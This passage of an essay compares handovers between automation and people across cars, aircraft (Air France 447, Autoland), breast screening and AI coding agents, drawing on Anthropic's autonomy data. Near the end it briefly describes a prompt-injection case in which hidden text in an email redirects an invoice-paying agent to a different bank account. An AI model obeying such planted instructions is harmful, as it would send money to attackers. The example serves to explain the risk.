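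The system may still have to start the handover, because a passenger who is reading can't know when to take over. But designers and regulators can limit its discretion by setting a minimum warning time, listing places where the car must not stop, and giving emergency officials the power to send cars away. Any decision to let software make the remaining choices must be based on evidence about its handover requests.

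### The case for asking less

The crash record does support a different conclusion: a system that is much safer than people should defer less. Under the rule above, handing over beats continuing only if

*p* > *h* + (*T* + *D*)/*L*

With the earlier values and 15 seconds' warning, the right-hand side is 3%. If the software has a 0.1% chance of mishandling a scene, the expected harm is 0.1 points if it continues and 3 points if it hands over, so a handover meant as a precaution multiplies the expected harm by 30. Madras and colleagues' melanoma example follows the same logic. People also get less practice as software improves, as Bainbridge argued, so *h* may rise while *p* falls.

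This is a good argument against using a passenger as the backup for a very capable car, and for designs that stop safely by themselves. It is also an argument against routine checks that nearly always confirm the software's decision. Waymo's plan to make its cars more decisive at dark traffic signals was therefore probably sensible, but that depends on how often an agent's answer had prevented a mistake, which Waymo has not published.

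The argument is weaker when the software has detected a particular problem. In the table of invented numbers, the software makes a mistake in about one in 9,000 scenes overall but in one in ten hard ones. The rule depends on the chance of a mistake in the scene ahead, which the low average understates if the car has just met a hard scene. The danger of a transfer also matters less when the system requests advice from a remote person, because a stationary car can wait for the advice without anyone taking the wheel.

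A company could measure whether its cars ask agents for help too often or too rarely. For each request, the software would record what it would have done without an answer, and reviewers would later compare both that choice and the agent's answer with the full recording. They would also review a random sample of scenes in which the car did not ask, to find requests it should have made. None of this would delay a trip. Outsiders can't make this comparison while companies withhold even the number of requests.

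## Do the lessons hold for aircraft, medicine and AI agents?

Passing a hard case to a person works best when the case isn't urgent. A radiologist can look at a doubtful scan the next day, but an airline pilot may have less than a minute to deal with a failure. AI agents, which use tools to do things such as edit files or send messages, can usually wait for an answer, although stopping halfway through a job can also do damage.

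The table compares these settings with a Level 3 car on five tests.

| Test | Level 3 car | Airliner on autopilot | Breast screening | AI agent writing software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a safe way to stop? | Often, if the car can reach a shoulder | No, it must keep flying until it lands | Yes, a scan can wait | Usually, but not halfway through some jobs |
| How much time does the person have? | About 10 seconds | Seconds to minutes | Hours or days | Usually as long as they want |
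| Can anyone detect errors? | Collisions at once, misread scenes often not | Failed instruments usually, the cause less easily | Some missed cancers appear up to two years later | Software tests catch many, but others appear later |
| Can researchers count exposure? | Yes, in miles | Yes, in flights or hours | Yes, in people screened | Not in any common unit |
| Is the person better on the cases passed over? | Only if ready in time | Not reliably | Unclear, but people with software do at least as well as people alone | Unknown |

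### Air France 447

On the evening of May 31, 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people aboard. About three and a half hours into the flight, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. Eight minutes later, at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, and the autopilot switched itself off.

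| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | One co-pilot says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up |
| 11 s | The other says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 s | The left-hand display shows the correct speed again, with the aircraft near 37,000 feet |
| 46 s | A continuous stall warning begins, and the pilot keeps pulling the nose up |
| About 1 min | All the speed displays agree again, and the aircraft peaks near 38,000 feet |
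| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone aboard |

In a driving simulator, this would count as an excellent takeover time, but the pilot responded wrongly. A wing stalls, or loses much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. Even without the autopilot, the aircraft tended to hold its height by itself, so gentle corrections to keep the wings level would probably have been enough at first.

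French investigators found several reasons why two qualified pilots did not recognise the stall. No message on their screens identified the speed readings as the problem. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made them worry about flying too fast. The Airbus's computers normally prevent a stall, but that protection was lost when the speed readings were, and the pilot may not have realised it. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude, which fits Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people out of practice for the hardest moments.

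The stall warning became misleading. Below 60 knots, the computers treated the measurements that triggered it as invalid, so the warning stopped when the aircraft was flying slowest. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning came back. On at least two occasions he then pulled up, which stopped it again. More practice might have helped him recognise the stall, but it would not have fixed a warning that sounded when he correctly lowered the nose.

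The co-pilots had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, more than four times the minimum that a Level 3 car must give its driver. The original fault cleared within about a minute. More time therefore helps only if the person can work out what has gone wrong, and a handover should identify the failed part and leave the vehicle stable.

The captain came back to an aircraft that was near its old altitude but dropping fast, and he had not seen the climb that caused the stall. The co-pilots could only tell him that they had lost control and had tried everything. A remote assistant who joins a stopped robotaxi can rewind the video, but the captain had to catch up while the aircraft was falling.

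One crash can't show how often such handovers fail. Other crews had lost their speed readings at cruising altitude without straying far from their flight path. But in the cases the investigators studied, the crews never carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed, and nearly all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. The airline, Airbus and the regulators had taken the safe outcomes as a sign that the written procedure was enough.

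### Taking over from the pilot

Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft and business jets, transfers control the other way, from pilot to machine. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes three ways to start it. A pilot or passenger can press a button. The system can also start itself if the pilot doesn't respond to its check after it has detected erratic flying and steadied the aircraft, or after an automatic emergency descent. It then chooses an airport, broadcasts a Mayday call and lands.

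A Level 3 car stops if its driver doesn't respond, but an aircraft can't stop in midair, so Autoland has to be able to finish the flight. According to the FAA, it can't detect other aircraft, doesn't check for notices of closed runways and won't change its route when a controller asks. A safe landing therefore depends partly on people clearing its path, and Autoland waits 25 seconds after the Mayday call so that controllers can move conflicting traffic. If it loses its GPS signal, it flies straight on until the signal returns.

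Regulators first certified Autoland in May 2020, and more than 2,500 aircraft now have it (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). The system is available on more than 15 models. Regulators approved it for more business jets this year (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*). Daleo found only one recorded use in a real emergency since certification.

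Garmin's emergency Autoland system first activated in service on December 20, 2025, after a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet near Aspen, Colorado. Thurber's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* reports that the pilots put on oxygen masks and the system engaged automatically. It flew to an airport near Denver, lowered the flaps and landing gear, landed, braked and shut down the engines. Nobody needed medical treatment, according to *King Air autolands in Colorado*, published by AOPA, an American pilots' association.

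Both pilots were conscious throughout. Their company told Thurber that they left Autoland on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. They watched it and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The company also said that Autoland is all-or-nothing, so the pilots could not take back only part of the work.

Autoland's automatic broadcasts wrongly reported "pilot incapacitation". Controllers cleared the airspace and prepared for an aircraft that nobody on board could fly. That was a sensible precaution, but a message that the pilots had not taken control would have been more accurate.

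The landing is encouraging, but one success is very little evidence of reliability. A system that failed half the time would still have an even chance of succeeding on its first use. The landing also didn't test Autoland with an unconscious pilot, the case Garmin designed it for. The argument for using Autoland in that case is still strong, because it only has to do better than an unconscious pilot, who has almost no chance of landing the aircraft.

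A military system has a longer record. Auto GCAS, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, predicts when an F-16 fighter is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up sharply. It waits until the last moment, and the pilot can override it. *Auto GCAS*, published by the aircraft's maker, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because the två counts were made at different dates. Both organisations helped to develop the system, and both counts seem to be several years old.

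One of those pilots was a student who had lost consciousness in a tight turn. The system pulled his aircraft out of its dive as he came round, and he then helped with the recovery. Preventing this kind of crash is a much easier problem than choosing when a car should hand over, because the computer has a map of the terrain and a model of how the aircraft can move, and one manoeuvre suits nearly every case. The system also avoids most unnecessary interventions by acting only when a crash is imminent, whereas a car has to alert its driver earlier than that.

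Probably neither system would have saved Flight 447. The plane was far from any runway, and Auto GCAS can pull an F-16 away from the ground only if it still has enough speed to climb.

### Sorting breast scans in advance

Medicine has a less abrupt way to divide work between software and people, in which the software sorts cases before anything is urgent. The largest test of this is a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

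Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the other group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

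The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The detection figures in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, and the other figures come from Gommers and colleagues.

| Outcome | Software and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
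|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The software group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but that difference could easily be chance, because the 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new method if its rate was no more than 20% higher, and it passed narrowly. The trial is good evidence that the software did not make screening much worse, but it does not establish that the software prevented interval cancers.

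The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening, not from having fewer appear later. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so for the software group it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55). If the interval rate had stayed at 1.76, the extra cancers found at screening would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%. If some of those cancers would never have caused symptoms, finding them did not help the women. The European panel thinks that most of the extra detection was useful, because the tumours were mainly small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

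Early results can also understate a benefit. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

The trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, as The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* notes. Interval cancers, like injuries in robotaxi research, are only a substitute for deaths, which take much longer to count.

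In MASAI, a radiologist read every scan, so the software was never used to decide between its own reading and a radiologist's. A programme that relied more on the software could let it clear low-scoring scans alone and send only the rest to radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* examined the scores the software gave to known cancers in past screenings. It was not a trial of letting software clear scans alone, but its results make a rough estimate possible.

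The software version that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. If nobody had read the scans with lower scores, the older version would have missed about one in eight of these cancers and the newer one about one in fifteen. A second reader adds less than the first, so MASAI could safely save time by using one reader instead of two on scans that the software should not have cleared by itself.

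However, radiologists were not always better. The newer version also gave its top score to 44.5% of interval cancers, in women whose scans radiologists had cleared. Some of those tumours may not have been visible yet, but radiologists may have missed others that the software could have helped them catch. Under the deferral rule, a system would need to predict whether the software or the radiologist was more likely to be right about each scan. A single risk score can't do that, because a high score doesn't indicate whether the radiologist will miss the cancer.

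Because the versions differ, an update can also change which women get a second reader. A hospital that relies on a trial of the old software has to check the new version, much as Waymo has to check each release before its cars use it.

Software can also send a patient for another test. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, software picked out women who had clear mammograms but still seemed to have a high risk of cancer. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" among those who then had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. For this task, the software only has to judge correctly who would benefit from a closer look, not who has cancer.

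None of this shows that a driver can take over in an emergency. A radiologist has as much time as needed to examine a still image, but a driver has to take control of a car that is already moving. In MASAI, one radiologist still read the scan even if the software gave a cancer too low a score. The nearest equivalent on the road is a decision made before the trip, such as sending a human driver when snow is forecast or keeping robotaxis off freeways with closed lanes. Robotaxi companies already do this when they limit where and in what conditions their cars operate, which avoids the takeover problem entirely.

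### How often coding agents ask

Many AI agents already stop and ask people for help. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and agents that other businesses had built on its models. The data cover late 2025 and early 2026, so they describe agents less capable than today's.

Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted by the user. One in a thousand stretches of work lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025, and more than 45 minutes by early January.

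Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests it had some ability to recognise its own uncertainty. But Anthropic cautions that it may have stopped at the wrong moments or asked unnecessary questions.

The agent often stopped for reasons other than danger. In 35% of stops, it offered a choice of approaches, and in 12% it needed a password or other access. Only 11% were requests for approval before an action. A robotaxi that asks whether a road is closed needs a fact about the world, but a coding agent often needs to know what its user wants, and however skilled it is, it has to ask or guess.

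Users changed how they supervised Claude Code as they gained experience. By default, they must approve each action, but they can turn this requirement off. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for newer users.

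Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. That may be right, but people supervise a Level 2 car the same way, and the interruptions don't show how many mistakes users missed. Experienced users may also have given the agent harder tasks that needed more correction. And users who approve every action have less reason to interrupt, because they can refuse the next step.

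The study can't show whether asking improves results. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the models and the product improved over the same months, so Claude Code may have needed less help. Comparing tasks in which it asked with tasks in which it didn't would also be misleading, because it asks more about hard tasks, which are more likely to fail anyway.

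A better test would work like MASAI. Researchers would give the same tasks to two versions of an agent, only one of which could ask questions, and compare the finished work and the time people spent on it. They could also vary when the agent asked. Anthropic makes the product and used its own model to classify the sessions, so ideally an independent team would run the test.

### Stopping in the middle of a job

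A coding agent that stops before changing anything rarely does harm. Stopping later can be worse than either finishing or never starting.

An AI agent that stops partway through a task to ask a question may create a bigger problem than the one it asked about if the user is away. Suppose an agent is moving 100,000 customer records from an old database to a new one and stops after 60,000. If the company's website still uses the old database, customers keep placing orders and the copies in the new one go out of date. If the website has already switched to the new database, 40,000 customers are missing from it.

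Payments have a similar weak point. An agent sends $5,000 to a supplier, and the connection fails before the bank confirms the payment. The supplier may not have the money if the agent stops there, but may get $10,000 if it tries again.

Engineers had ways to deal with such failures long before AI agents existed. For the database, the agent can copy records while the old system stays in use, and record its last completed step, called a checkpoint, after every 1,000 records. If it stops, it has to repeat fewer than 1,000. It then copies any changes customers have made in the meantime, checks the result and switches the website to the new database in one step. The company can keep the old database for a while so that it can switch back.

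The agent can attach a unique reference to the payment. If the bank supports this, it uses the reference to recognise a repeated request and does not pay twice. Databases can also group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all.

These methods give an agent places to stop safely, as hard shoulders do for cars on a motorway. The agent should ask its questions before it starts a series of steps that it can't safely interrupt, just as a car should not drive onto a rail crossing until there is room on the far side. An agent also needs permission to finish or undo the current step when someone tells it to stop, unless continuing would do more harm than stopping immediately.

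Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of AI agent actions in a sample of nearly a million were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a job with 200 actions would have about an 80% chance of including at least one. In practice they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would make it easier to require approval for them without interrupting everything else.

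About 73% of the actions appeared to involve a person in some way. The true share is probably lower, because the model that classified them sometimes misclassified actions with no human involvement. The measured share was 67% for complex work and 87% for simple work, so people seem to supervise individual steps less closely in complex work, where mistakes may be harder to spot.

### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

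A robotaxi does one kind of job inside a mapped area, but an agent may both fix programs and answer customers' emails. Nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample were in software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. Programmers can often run a test to see whether the agent's code works, but there is no equally quick test of a legal argument or a medical summary. A good record in software is therefore weak evidence about other work, even if the same model does both.

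Harm from an agent's mistake may also take a long time to appear. Most car crashes are obvious at once, but a wrong formula in a company's accounts may go unnoticed until an audit, and a security flaw until someone exploits it. An agent's recent record will then look better than it is, just as a screening programme looks better before the interval cancers appear. MASAI's researchers dealt with this by following the women for two years. Few companies are likely to follow an agent's finished work for that long, and by then they may have replaced the model several times.

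Agents may also face people who try to deceive them. Suppose an agent that pays invoices reads an email with hidden text telling it to use a different bank account. It might handle 999 of every 1,000 ordinary invoices correctly and still follow the hidden instruction every time. An attacker can try many versions and reuse the one that works, so the usual statistics for rare, independent accidents don't apply. Asking the user may not help if the question contains the false account number and nothing to check it against. People do occasionally interfere with robotaxis, but most hazards a car meets don't adapt to its weaknesses.

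The remaining difficulty is measuring exposure. Researchers can compare two fleets by mile because a mile is the same length for both, even if some miles are more dangerous, but agents have no equivalent unit. A later study by Anthropic covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people, but a session can be one small correction or a whole day's work. Hours are no better, because a faster model does more in each one. Counting actions treats correcting a spelling mistake and making a bank transfer as equal, and gives more weight to jobs with many small steps. Anthropic also can't reliably tell which actions belong to the same session when other businesses run the agents.

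Companies could still report narrower measures, such as how many payments their agents sent and how many went to the wrong account, or how many databases the agents changed and how many had to be restored. Those rates would not combine into a single safety record like Waymo's, but each would have a clear denominator, and companies could compare it with the rate for people doing the same work.
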